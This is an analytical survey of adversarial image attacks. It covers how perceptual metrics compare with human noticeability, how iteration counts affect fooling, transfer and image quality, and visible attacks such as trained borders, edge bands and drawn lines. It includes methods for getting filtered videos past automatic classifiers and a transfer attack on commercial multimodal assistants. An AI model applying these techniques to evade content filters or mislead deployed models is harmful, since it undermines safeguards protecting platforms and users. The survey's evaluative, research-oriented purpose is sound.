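Sen and colleagues tested when viewers first notice a change in an image. Each trial began with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. Viewers pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. They could also step back to see the original. Of 68 people recruited online, 42 passed the attention checks, in which a picture suddenly turned noisy at a known step.

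The experiment used ten kinds of perturbation. Eight changed a chosen set of pixel values by equal amounts, for example a rectangle, scattered dots or the area around the animal's eyes. The other two came from attacks on Inception v3: the one-step attack and PGD, which takes many small gradient steps. If a metric matched human vision, all the just-noticeable versions of one photograph would get about the same score. They did not:

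| Measure | Photograph | Just-noticeable change | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (steps) | Cat | 8-by-12-pixel rectangle | 35 |
| | | 101-by-101-pixel square | 12 |
| L2 (steps) | Macaw | PGD perturbation | about 1,049 |
| | | Equal change to every value | about 4,402 |
| Distance in Inception v3's last hidden layer | Macaw | 288 scattered red values | 1.8 |
| | | PGD perturbation | 13.6 |

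SSIM failed the same kind of test on the panda image. It gave clearly different scores to the one-step attack and to an equal change to every pixel value, even though both were just noticeable.

In the cat image, viewers noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37 steps. When the 288 red values were scattered at random, the median was 62 steps. No pixel norm can account for this difference, because norms ignore where the changed pixels are and so treat the two changes as equal in size when the steps are equal.

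Spreading a change over more of the panda picture made the change harder to see. Viewers noticed a changed 101-by-101 square at 6 steps, but noticed a change to every value in the picture only at 9.5 steps. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

In decibels, the L2 figures for the macaw are about 42.0 dB for the just-noticeable PGD perturbation and about 29.5 dB for the just-noticeable equal change to every value. So half of the viewers noticed an adversarial perturbation that meets the 40 dB rule, and half missed the equal change even though it falls just short of the 30 dB rule. No single PSNR threshold can be right for both. These viewers could flip back to the original at any time, unlike those in the bird survey.

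The 3-norm fitted people's judgments best of all the measures Sen and colleagues tried. It cubes changes, whereas L2 squares them, so it gives more weight to large ones. Even its scores varied a lot between just-noticeable images. The experiment used only three photographs and mostly artificial perturbations, so it can't show which metric is best for adversarial images in general.

Sen and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Fezza and colleagues, because a metric can separate slight damage from severe damage and still misplace the point at which people begin to notice it. Sen and colleagues didn't test MAD or LPIPS. MAD might have done better on the just-noticeable images, since one half of it estimates visibility. Their last-layer distance resembles LPIPS, but it uses a layer trained to recognise objects and isn't weighted using human judgements.

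### Two metrics, one set of images

Different metrics can lead to different conclusions about the same attacks. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked programs designed to tell AI-generated pictures from photographs. One of them, *AEROBLADE* (2024), runs a picture through an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses the picture into a short code and rebuilds it. The autoencoder usually rebuilds pictures from its own generator more accurately than real photographs, so a low LPIPS distance between a picture and its rebuilt version suggests that the picture is AI-generated.

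Demchenko and colleagues wanted generated pictures to pass as real, so they looked for perturbations that make the rebuilt version of each picture worse. One variant pushes the compressed code as far as possible from the original code. The other directly increases the LPIPS distance between the attacked picture and its rebuilt version. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, both reduced a detector's performance to chance or below.

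| Attack variant at 3/255 | SSIM with original | LPIPS from original |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the compressed code away | about 0.96 | about 0.24 |
| Increases LPIPS to the rebuilt version | about 0.96 | about 0.38 |

SSIM scores the two variants equally, while LPIPS rates the second as much further from the original. Demchenko and colleagues follow LPIPS and call the first variant reasonably imperceptible and the second more apparent. They did not test human viewers, so it is unknown which metric better matches human judgment.

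Part of the second variant's LPIPS score of 0.38 may reflect how sensitive the network inside LPIPS is to this perturbation, and not what a person would see. The attack follows LPIPS's own gradients, so it changes the picture in ways that strongly affect that network. Sen and colleagues found the same pattern with Inception v3, where a just-noticeable attack on the network moved its last layer more than seven times as far as just-noticeable dots did.

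LPIPS can also understate visible distortion. Demchenko and colleagues note that JPEG compression got lower LPIPS scores than their attacks, even though it caused significant visible artefacts.

### Ordinary edits as a yardstick

An LPIPS of 0.067 is hard to interpret by itself, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared their attacks on the confidence of vision-language models with two harmless edits. They either saved the picture as a JPEG at quality 95, which discards very little, or cropped two pixels and resized the picture to its original dimensions.

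| Change | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack did about as much damage as the small crop when measured by LPIPS, but far less when measured by SSIM. By LPIPS, it also did eleven times as much damage as the JPEG compression. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small and say that close inspection reveals it in a minority of pictures.

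Comparing the attack with JPEG is more useful than comparing it with the crop, because the attack and JPEG both leave every object in its place. The crop comparison mostly shows how the metrics respond to misalignment. Cropping moves nearly everything in the picture by up to a pixel or two, which lowers the SSIM score but is rarely noticed by people. The attack's better score therefore doesn't mean it is harder to see than the crop.

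Averages also don't show the worst cases. Mean LPIPS ranged only from 0.051 to 0.080 across the four models and three sets of questions, but individual pictures had an LPIPS as high as 0.385 and an SSIM as low as 0.666. An inspector who checks many altered pictures needs to see only one this bad to become suspicious.

LPIPS values from different papers are hard to compare. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report 0.067 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, while Demchenko and colleagues report 0.24 at 3/255, less than half that budget. The attacks and pictures differed, and LPIPS also comes in several versions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the one built on AlexNet, other researchers use VGG, and Demchenko and colleagues' detectors use only the second layer. Scoring a benign edit with the same version on the same pictures gives the reader a reference point.

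### Fooling the metric

A learned metric is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it in the same way as a classifier. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models*, fooled four models that rate a picture's quality without comparing it with an original. Their attack needs only the model's scores. It first moves every pixel value up or down by 3/255 at random. It then replaces randomly placed square patches of this noise with new ones, and keeps a replacement whenever the score moves in the desired direction.

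In one example, the predicted quality of a good photograph fell from 8.52 to 0.25, and in another, that of a poor photograph rose from 3.44 to 9.72. A perturbation of this strength has a PSNR of at least 38.6 dB, so PSNR would indicate only a slight change in both cases. Ran and colleagues give the example of phone makers who submit test photographs to a rating service, where altered files could reverse the ranking of two cameras.

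LPIPS was not among the models they attacked, and because it compares an image with an original, its score is probably harder to push to such extremes. But its gradients are available to anyone, and Demchenko and colleagues' second variant shows that an attack can use them. When they replaced LPIPS in their attack with mean squared error, another measure of the same difference, the attack was considerably less effective against the detectors, which rely on LPIPS.

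The same problem arises, less obviously, when researchers build a quality metric into an attack to limit the visible damage, as Fezza and colleagues recommend. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) does this with SSIM, and shows two images that are almost equally far from the original by L1 (the sum of all the changes), L2 and L∞. A person can easily classify the one made by an attack designed around perceptual similarity, but the one made by an older attack is unrecognisable. So a perceptual metric can help an attack avoid some ugly results. But a high SSIM for such an attack isn't independent evidence of quality, because the attack was optimised for it.

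A metric's errors matter more when an attacker searches for the perturbation that scores best. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 perturbations that fool the model and look equally bad to people, and the metric's errors on them are independent and normally distributed. The best-scoring perturbation is then the one the metric overrates most, typically by 3.2 standard deviations. With MAD's error of 0.275, that is 0.9 of a grade, enough for an image that viewers find slightly annoying to score almost as well as one with perceptible but not annoying distortion. Errors on real candidates are not independent, but an optimiser that follows the metric's gradient searches for such errors more efficiently than random sampling does.

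None of the six attacks that Fezza and colleagues tested was designed to score well on SSIM or MAD, so the correlations they measured don't carry over to attacks that optimise these metrics.

Grading an attack with a different metric from the one it used during its search helps if the two metrics make different errors. Ran and colleagues' perturbations did not transfer from one quality model to another, which suggests that independently trained models often make different errors. PSNR can't independently check an attack that already minimises L2, and an AlexNet version of LPIPS isn't fully independent of a VGG version, since both networks learned from the same photographs. Attacks that use a metric during the search need testing with human viewers more than other attacks do.

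## How the number of iterations affects fooling and image quality

The one-step attack makes its whole allowed change at once. Most other attacks build the perturbation in small steps, computing a new gradient after each one, and may run for ten iterations or several hundred. More iterations nearly always help to fool the model that supplies the gradients. Whether they also make the image look worse depends on whether the attack limits the total change, sets no limit, or searches for the smallest change that works.

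### The iterated attack and its limit

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, describe the plain iterated attack as a gradient-sign step followed by a clip:

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x_t,y))\big)$$

Here x_t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The clip, also called a projection, moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. BIM is another name for this attack, and PGD is the same loop started from a random point within ε of the original.

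Take a pixel value of 120, a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. If the gradient calls for brightening every time, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the clip returns it to 128. No value can reach the limit before step 4, and none can pass it afterwards:

| After step | Largest possible change | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/255 | 42.1 dB |
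| 2 | 4/255 | 36.1 dB |
| 3 | 6/255 | 32.6 dB |
| 4 or any later step | 8/255 | 30.1 dB |

From step 4 on, iterations move some values back from the limit and others towards it, so the average change can still grow for a while although the maximum cannot. If a coin toss decided the direction of every step, a value would eventually be equally likely to sit at any of the nine positions from −8 to +8 in steps of two. The typical (root-mean-square) change would then be 5.2 brightness steps, and the PSNR 33.9 dB. Real gradients are not random, but the PSNR cannot fall below 30.1 dB whatever the gradients are.

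The effect of adding iterations depends on the step size, α. Yin and colleagues set α to ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so the steps add up to exactly ε and clipping is unnecessary. Raising T therefore divides the same total distance into smaller steps. Other attacks keep α fixed, so raising T makes the path longer within the same limits.

### More fooling at a bounded cost

With full access to the model, an attack needs only a few iterations to achieve most of the fooling that the perturbation limit allows. At a limit of 16/255, Yin and colleagues' one-step attack fooled four undefended networks on 57.9% to 79.3% of pictures, depending on the network. Ten iterations, recomputing the gradient each time, raised this to between 99.4% and 100%.

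*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports an exception for models that combine sound and video, where the iterated attack did not always beat the one-step attack, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

With the same perturbation budget, an iterated attack will often produce an image closer to the original than a one-step attack does. The one-step attack moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16/255, which gives a PSNR of about 24.0 dB. With ten steps of 1.6/255, a value moves that far only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the signs were random, the typical change would be 16/√10, or about 5 brightness levels, and the PSNR would be 34.0 dB. Real attacks should fall between these two PSNRs, so a white-box attacker who iterates can raise the fooling rate while also keeping the image closer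 to the original.

### Damage without a cap

In *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020) describe an iterated gradient-sign attack that feeds each output back in as the next input, but they state no clip to limit the total change. Without one, a pixel value whose gradient never changes sign moves by α·T after T iterations of step size α. If the signs are random, the typical change is α·√T. At 2/255 per step, a hundred iterations would change values by about 20 brightness steps if the signs are random, and would drive most values to black or white if the signs are constant.

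Bassett and colleagues ran only five to ten iterations in their main tests, which kept the damage small. The error that Fort found in an attack on a multi-resolution defence had the same effect on a larger scale.

### Searching for the smallest change

An attack with a fixed budget may keep changing the image after the model is already wrong. In the linear example where all weights have magnitude 0.01 and a picture scores +3, changing about half of the picture's 150,528 values by one brightness step is enough to flip the label, and the PSNR is then about 51 dB. An attack that continues to a limit of 8/255 fools the same model but lowers the PSNR to 30.1 dB. Minimum-distortion attacks are designed to avoid this unnecessary distortion, using different methods.

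DeepFool moves straight towards the decision boundary, the surface in the space of pictures where the model's answer changes. If f is the score, with the boundary at zero, and g is its gradient, the shortest step to the boundary of a linear model is

$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}\,g$$

For a linear model, one such step lands exactly on the boundary. A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool recomputes f and g after each step and continues until the label changes. Raising the iteration limit therefore makes no difference to an image that has already crossed the boundary. As Bassett and colleagues note, DeepFool can't target a particular wrong label.

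The attack by Carlini and Wagner minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\cdot h(x+\delta)$$

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation δ. The second, h, penalises the image until the model gives the wrong answer with a chosen margin. After that, only the size term has an effect, so further iterations shrink the perturbation until it is only just large enough to work. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack is slow because it has to try several values of c.

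Boundary-walking attacks need only the model's answers. They start from a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and move it towards the original while the answer stays wrong. Suppose the boundary is a straight line 3 units from the original, and the walk starts on the line, 4 units from its nearest point to the original. The perturbation has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 at the start, about 3.6 after the image moves two units along the line, and 3 at the nearest point. Each iteration that shortens the perturbation improves image quality, and an attacker who stops early is left with a visibly bad picture.

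An example from Bassett and colleagues shows how much smaller a perturbation can be when the attack searches for a small one. They made the network Inception v3 label a submarine as a breakwater, using both the iterated gradient-sign attack and L-BFGS. L-BFGS, the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues had used, penalises distance from the original image.

| Attack | Network's confidence in "breakwater" | L2 size of perturbation |
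|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient-sign | 100% | 3.82 |
| L-BFGS | 44% | 1.89 |

Halving the L2 size raises the PSNR by about 6 dB. Bassett and colleagues could still see artefacts in the sky in both pictures, and they suspect that L-BFGS concentrates large changes in a few places. An image misclassified with lower confidence lies just past the model's decision boundary, so saving it in another format may restore the right label. It also may not fool a different model, whose boundary lies elsewhere.

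### Why extra steps can hurt transfer

Yin and colleagues varied the number of attack steps from 1 to 20 at a perturbation strength of 16/255. They computed the attacks on Inception v3 and tested them on that network and a related one, Inception v4. White-box success (on Inception v3) stayed at or near 100% once the attack had a few steps, while transfer success (on Inception v4) fell as the number of steps rose.

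They compare this to overfitting. A network trained too closely on one set of pictures does badly on new ones, and in the same way a perturbation fitted too closely to the surrogate relies on details that other networks don't share. A common remedy is momentum, which steers by a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_xJ(\theta,x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_xJ(\theta,x_t,y)\rVert_1}$$

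The attack then steps in the direction of the sign of g. With μ = 1, all past gradients count equally, so a brief reversal in the gradient rarely changes whether a pixel's value is rising or falling.

The table shows results from Yin and colleagues alongside those of Wang and colleagues, who used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. All attacks had a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
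|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.2% | 32.1% | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 100% | 27.5% | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100% | 54.3% | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |

Yin and colleagues write that transfer fell as the number of steps increased for all the iterated attacks, including the one with momentum, but the momentum attack's success must have risen before it began to fall. With one step, it has no past gradients to add, so it is identical to the one-step attack and fools Inception v4 on 32.1% of pictures. At ten steps, it fools the model on 54.3%.

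More steps don't always make the plain attack transfer worse, either. Yin and colleagues used each of four undefended networks as a surrogate for the other three, giving twelve pairs. The ten-step attack transferred worse than the one-step attack in nine pairs and better in three, all between members of the Inception family. Against three adversarially trained networks, the ten-step attack did worse every time, usually succeeding about half as often. These results fit the overfitting account, since details of the surrogate should carry over best to its close relatives.

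Part of the drop may occur simply because the plain iterated attack usually changes the picture less than the one-step attack does, for the reason given above, and smaller perturbations transfer less. Momentum keeps pixel values moving in one direction, which should make the perturbation larger on average as well as better aimed. Neither paper reports the average change, so their results don't separate the two effects. Some of momentum's advantage in transfer could come from larger changes that reduce the image's fidelity, even though the budget is the same.

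### Whether the drop persists in recent attacks

Adversarial images from the plain attack transfer less well to other networks as the number of iterations increases. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ten steps transferred worse than one to all seven of the other undefended networks they tested. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability* found the same decline, which momentum reduced but did not eliminate. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that three attacks that accumulate gradients, including the momentum attack, gain nothing from more iterations and can lose transfer if they run too long. Its own method does benefit, because further iterations bring in more varied surrogate models.

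Newer attacks that vary the picture or the surrogate along the way mostly level off instead. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, pull a photograph towards a target picture using five image encoders. At each step they make five copies of the photograph with different brightness and colour balance, and average the gradients. They tested 100 to 500 steps on six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 100 pairs of pictures per model:

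| Steps | 100 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 69.5% | 85.5% | 82.5% | 84.5% |

The budget was 16/255 and the step size 1/255, so a pixel value could reach the limit after 16 steps. The gain of 16 points between 100 and 300 steps therefore didn't come from a larger maximum change. Success dropped on all six models at 400 steps but had mostly recovered by 500, which looks more like a plateau with some noise than steady overfitting. Each average covers 600 answers, so the sampling error is about 1.5 points. The choice of pictures matters more, since the average at 300 steps was 75.0% over the full 1,000 pairs.

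Jia and colleagues report image quality for only three pictures, with PSNRs of 29.8, 30.3 and 32.5 dB. These correspond to typical changes of about 6 to 8 brightness levels, half the budget or less, so hundreds of iterations evidently did not push most values to the limit. Three pictures at one setting cannot show whether increasing the iterations from 100 to 300 made the perturbation easier to see.

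*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) varies a different kind of iteration, the "inner iterations", which are extra gradients that an attack computes around the current image before it takes a step. Success rises strongly up to about 15 inner iterations, and the paper uses 20. They improve the direction of each step without adding steps, so this result doesn't contradict the decline in the plain attack.

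### An image-quality curve over iterations

Papers often report fooling rates by number of steps, but they rarely measure image quality that way. *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) includes such a measurement. Its method, VCPro, adds noise to a person's photographs so that an image generator trained on them produces poor likenesses. The perturbation budget was 8/255 and the step size was 1/255.

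They measured the damage to the photographs with FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images. A version of the Inception network turns every image into a list of numbers. FID summarises each collection by the mean μ of those lists and their covariance Σ, which records how the numbers vary together, and then computes

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

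Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the network produced only one number per image, FID would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. For example, means of 10 and 13 with standard deviations of 4 and 2 would give an FID of 9 + 4 = 13. Identical collections score 0, and higher scores are worse.

Mi and colleagues found that FID and protection both rose quickly at first as the iterations increased. FID then kept rising slowly, which means the photographs kept getting worse, while protection levelled off. To measure protection, they automatically rated the generator's pictures from 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect) and added the ratings for two ways of training the generator. A lower total means better protection. The total fell from 7.56 without protection to 4.37 after 720 iterations, when FID was 27.04. They stopped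 there because further iterations added little protection and continued to lower image quality.

FID depends on the number and kind of images, so 27.04 means little outside this test. In the same test, the method scored 22.98 with a budget of 4/255 and 48.67 with 16/255. FID also relies on a network of the kind that adversarial noise disturbs, so it may exaggerate damage that people would not notice. But viewers did see a difference at 720 iterations. When they compared VCPro's pictures with unaltered photographs, 64% of votes favoured the unaltered ones in one collection of faces and 77% in another. Mi and colleagues did not ask viewers about other iteration counts, so the evidence for how image quality changes with the number of iterations comes only from FID.

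The steady decline in quality is a little surprising, because VCPro also penalises visible change, much as the attack by Carlini and Wagner does. It probably happens because the loop starts from a clean photograph and builds up its perturbation, whereas a boundary walk starts from a bad picture and improves it. A penalty on size shrinks the perturbation only once the other goal stops rewarding extra disruption, and in VCPro that goal keeps rewarding it. Making the penalty ten times heavier lowered FID from 27.04 to 15.33 but gave somewhat weaker protection (4.75 instead of 4.37). Adjusting the penalty is a more direct way to get a cleaner picture than changing the number of iterations.

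The published outline of VCPro's algorithm limits the change in each round but not the total. Following it literally for 720 rounds would add enough noise to obscure the photograph. The program that Mi and colleagues ran probably did limit the total, because the reported PSNR of 35.3 dB is well above 30.1 dB, the lowest possible when no pixel value changes by more than 8/255.

### Destroying the picture while keeping the label

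Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reversed the usual aim by changing photographs so heavily that people could no longer recognize what they showed, while the network still gave the original label. These images are also adversarial under the broad definition used by Tramèr and colleagues, because the model assigns an object label where people would name no object.

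The method is the iterated gradient-sign attack with the sign reversed, so each step makes the network more certain of the correct label. The steps continue until the image is far from the original photograph. A single large step fails because the gradient at the photograph does not predict the network's output that far away.

Nie and colleagues tested 50 to 400 iterations at a perturbation size of 80/255, on 1,000 photographs that the networks had classified correctly. They used four variants of the attack, with and without momentum. At 400 iterations, Inception v3, the network that supplied the gradients, still gave the original label for about 92% to 97% of the images, depending on the variant. It misclassified more of them at fewer iterations. For example, it labelled one altered image of a dog a tray after 100 iterations and a spider web after 250. By 400 iterations, it correctly labelled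 several images that it had misclassified earlier.

Nie and colleagues could make out nothing useful in the images they show from beyond 100 iterations. They did not test other viewers, but the metrics make it very likely that others would see nothing useful either. At 250 iterations, SSIM was below 0.01 and PSNR was between 6.0 and 7.3 dB. If no pixel value had changed by more than 80 out of 255, PSNR would have been at least 10.1 dB. The perturbation size of 80/255 therefore can't have been an upper limit, unless PSNR was calculated on a different brightness scale. Their definition requires a change of at least a given size, so this attack belongs with those that let damage accumulate.

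Momentum could replace many of the iterations. When all past gradients counted equally, both momentum variants kept the label on 99% of images after 250 steps. No variant reached that rate in the 400-step test, where older gradients counted for less.

The labels held only for the network that supplied the gradients. At 250 iterations, no other network recognised more than 3.8% of the images, and 400 iterations did not raise that rate. The extra iterations had fitted the images to features that one network used to identify a dog or an owl, but that people and the other networks did not use.

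## The thickness of borders, lines and other visible marks

A black line drawn across a photograph changes a few hundred pixels by as much as the file allows and leaves the rest unchanged. People see it at once, since Sen and colleagues' viewers noticed even a small rectangle at about 35 brightness steps, and a black line on a pale wall differs by 200 or more. An attacker who uses such marks is no longer trying to hide them. Their effect on the viewer depends on how much area they cover and how distracting or suspicious they look.

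### What ε and PSNR miss

For attacks with visible marks, ε is usually close to its maximum, so it doesn't distinguish a dot from a scrawl. PSNR takes both area and contrast into account. If a share ρ of the pixel values changes by d brightness steps each and the rest stay the same, then

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{d}+10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\rho}$$

A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels. Turning 400 of them from black to white gives a PSNR of 21 dB, whether they form a square, three thin curves or a scatter of dots. Noise of up to 16/255 over the whole picture gives at least 24 dB. The picture with the three curves therefore has a worse PSNR than the noisy one, although more than 99% of its pixels are unchanged.

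The shape also affects how often the marks fool a network. Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scratches*, compared three shapes on ResNet-50, using attacks that see only the model's confidence scores:

| Up to 400 changed pixels | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Any pixels in the picture | 99.9% |
| Three curves, each one pixel wide | 97.9% |
| One square of 20 by 20 pixels | 79.5% |

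Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) report the figure for the square in *Sparse-RS*. They designed both the square attack and the one that may change any pixels. Both attacks search at random, like Ran and colleagues' attack on quality models, and keep any change that brings the model closer to a wrong answer.

The differences are larger with only 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture. In tests by Giulivi and colleagues, the any-pixel attack fooled the network on 83.9% of pictures, and a single curve fooled it on 55.8%. Scattered dots use a pixel limit most efficiently, but they would be hard to paint on a road sign. A curve can pass for a scratch or graffiti, and a person could in principle draw it with a marker.

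### Borders around the picture

A border can fool a network without covering any of the picture. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who uploads forbidden videos and wants to get them past an automatic filter without spoiling them for the audience. The pirated boxing match that Gilmer and colleagues describe is much the same situation.

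The attack uses the same border for all pictures. It starts with a border of random colours, places it around a batch of training pictures, and calculates how each border pixel affects the network's error. It then adjusts the border to increase the error, and repeats this with new batches. Once the border is trained, attacking a new picture only requires pasting the border around it.

PSNR has nothing to measure here. Every original pixel keeps its value, and the border pixels have no counterpart in the original. Area is a better measure of the cost. A border W pixels wide around a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up the following share of the enlarged picture:

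$$1-\left(\frac{224}{224+2W}\right)^2$$

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which was 76.1% without a border.

| Border width | Share of pixels | Trained border | Random colours | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1.8% | 10.5% | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| 2 pixels | 3.5% | 0.44% | 67.6% | 72.9% |
| 3 pixels | 5.1% | 0.11% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| 4 pixels | 6.8% | 0.10% | 67.3% | 72.3% |

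Widening the trained border from one pixel to two removes nearly all of the network's remaining correct answers, and widening it further has almost no effect. The pattern matters far more than the presence of a border. A random control border two pixels wide removes about 11% of the network's correct answers, while a trained border of the same width removes more than 99%.

The trained border usually made the network classify pictures as "maypole", perhaps because maypoles are colourful. Żołna and colleagues checked whether the attack depended on this label by training four-pixel borders for eight randomly chosen labels. The network assigned the chosen label to 99.7% of pictures on average, and to at least 99.1% for each of the eight labels.

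The area a border covers doesn't predict an attack's success equally well for every model. The same researchers attacked a network that recognises human actions in short video clips of 112 by 112 pixels. A one-pixel border covers 3.5% of the frame, the same share as a two-pixel border on the photographs, but it lowered accuracy only from 86.0% to 65.8%. A four-pixel border, covering 12.9% of the frame, was needed to lower it to 2.1%. The networks and tasks differ in too many ways to tell why.

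A thicker border also survives resizing better. Some classifiers accept only one picture size, so Żołna and colleagues tried several ways of fitting the border in. These are the accuracies that remained:

| How the border fits in | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the picture, which grows | 10.5% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Around the picture, then everything shrinks to 224 by 224 | 56.1% | 20.0% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
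| Around a picture already shrunk to make room | 33.9% | 1.1% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Over the picture's own outer pixels | 43.8% | 3.2% | 0.33% | 0.12% |

Shrinking the framed picture blends each border pixel with its neighbours, which ruins much of the pattern in a one-pixel border but little of it in a four-pixel border. An uploader who expects a website to resize videos therefore has a reason to use four pixels, even though two are enough when the file is not altered.

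An attacker without access to the model's weights doesn't need a much wider border than one with access. Croce and colleagues covered the edges of pictures with two-pixel borders, searching for a different border for each picture. Using only confidence scores and up to 10,000 queries per picture, they fooled ResNet-50 on 94.0% of pictures and VGG-16 on 90.2%. With full access, borders tailored to each picture worked every time.

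How viewers judge these borders is less clear. The video border stays the same throughout, so it doesn't flicker, and the whole film remains visible. But a band of saturated colours may well look odd, and Żołna and colleagues didn't ask viewers about it. *SteeringFrames* (2026), which trains frames for models that handle both pictures and text, reports the share of changed pixels, LPIPS and a score for how natural the picture looks by itself. These measures describe a visible frame better than ε would, but they don't replace asking people.

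### A wider but fainter edge

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary*, Alrasheedi and Zhong (2023) keep the original content at the edge of the picture and add a perturbation to it, trading the width of the perturbed band against the strength of each change. People tend to look at the centre of a picture, so Alrasheedi and Zhong hope they will overlook changes at the edge.

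The search starts with a band one pixel wide. It takes up to 15 iterated gradient steps, each moving the values in the band by 10 brightness steps. If this fails, the search starts again from the clean picture with a band one pixel wider and a step size 25% smaller. The step sizes for the first five widths are 10, 7.5, 5.6, 4.2 and 3.2. From a width of six pixels the step size stays at its floor of 3, so beyond that point widening the band no longer reduces the strength of each step. (These numbers are for six convolutional networks. The settings for ViT, the other design they tested, start lower.)

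The next table shows the average success rate over eight models. The last column gives the typical change inside the band if the whole perturbation lies there. It is calculated for a 224 by 224 pixel picture with a PSNR of 41.4 dB, the reported average.

| Width of band | Share of picture | Success rate | Typical change in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 9% | 55.8% | 7.3 steps |
| 10 pixels | 17% | 81.6% | 5.3 steps |
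| 20 pixels | 33% | 95.2% | 3.8 steps |
| 30 pixels | 46% | 97.5% | 3.2 steps |
| 40 pixels | 59% | 98.7% | 2.8 steps |

Most of the gain comes from the first 20 pixels of thickness, but a band that thick already covers a third of the picture, which is a lot for a border.

The average PSNR of 41.4 dB is weak evidence that people won't notice the changes. While the step size is above its floor, Alrasheedi and Zhong's search accepts an image that fools the network only if it scores above 40 dB, and otherwise tries a wider band. Scores near 40 dB are therefore partly a result of the stopping rule. One model, whose images averaged 46.8 dB, also raises the overall average. The averages for the other seven models were between 38.1 and 41.0 dB.

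The untouched centre also improves the score, because PSNR averages over the whole picture. When the same researchers perturbed whole pictures to fool VGG-16, the images averaged 36.3 dB, compared with 39.8 dB for the edge attack. Yet Redgrave and Czajka's viewers detected most whole-picture perturbations at 4/255, which is within the range of typical changes in the table. People may be worse at spotting such changes near the edge, but the straight line where the noise stops could also reveal it. Alrasheedi and Zhong call the perturbation imperceptible but did not ask any viewers.

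Their comparison with a visible frame is also unreliable. For a five-pixel frame with arbitrary colours on VGG-16, they report a mean squared error of about 1,040 and a PSNR of 40.0 dB, slightly better than their own attack. But an error of 1,040 corresponds to a PSNR of about 18 dB, which is much more plausible for a frame that replaces the edge of the picture with bright noise.

### Lines, scratches and doodles

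People can reproduce some visible marks by hand. Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, fooled a small image classifier from the YOLO family with straight black lines. They varied the number of lines but fixed the thickness, so that a printed line would match one drawn with a whiteboard marker on A4 paper.

Their program builds up the drawing gradually. Every 100 steps it adds ten random lines, works out how strongly the model's error responds to moving the ends of each line, and keeps the most influential ones. Between these rounds it shifts the lines to increase the error. The table shows how often this changed the model's answer on 500 ImageNet pictures:

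| Maximum number of lines | 1 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 15.2% | 54.8% | 81.8% | 87.8% |

Each additional line helps less than the ones before it. The rate rises by about 13 points per line between one and four lines, but by only 2 points per line between nine and twelve. Total length may matter more than the number of lines. Khachaturov and colleagues also compared 25 to 35 short lines with 8 to 12 long ones, and the short lines did only marginally better. At the middle of each range, both drawings contain about 1,000 pixels of line.

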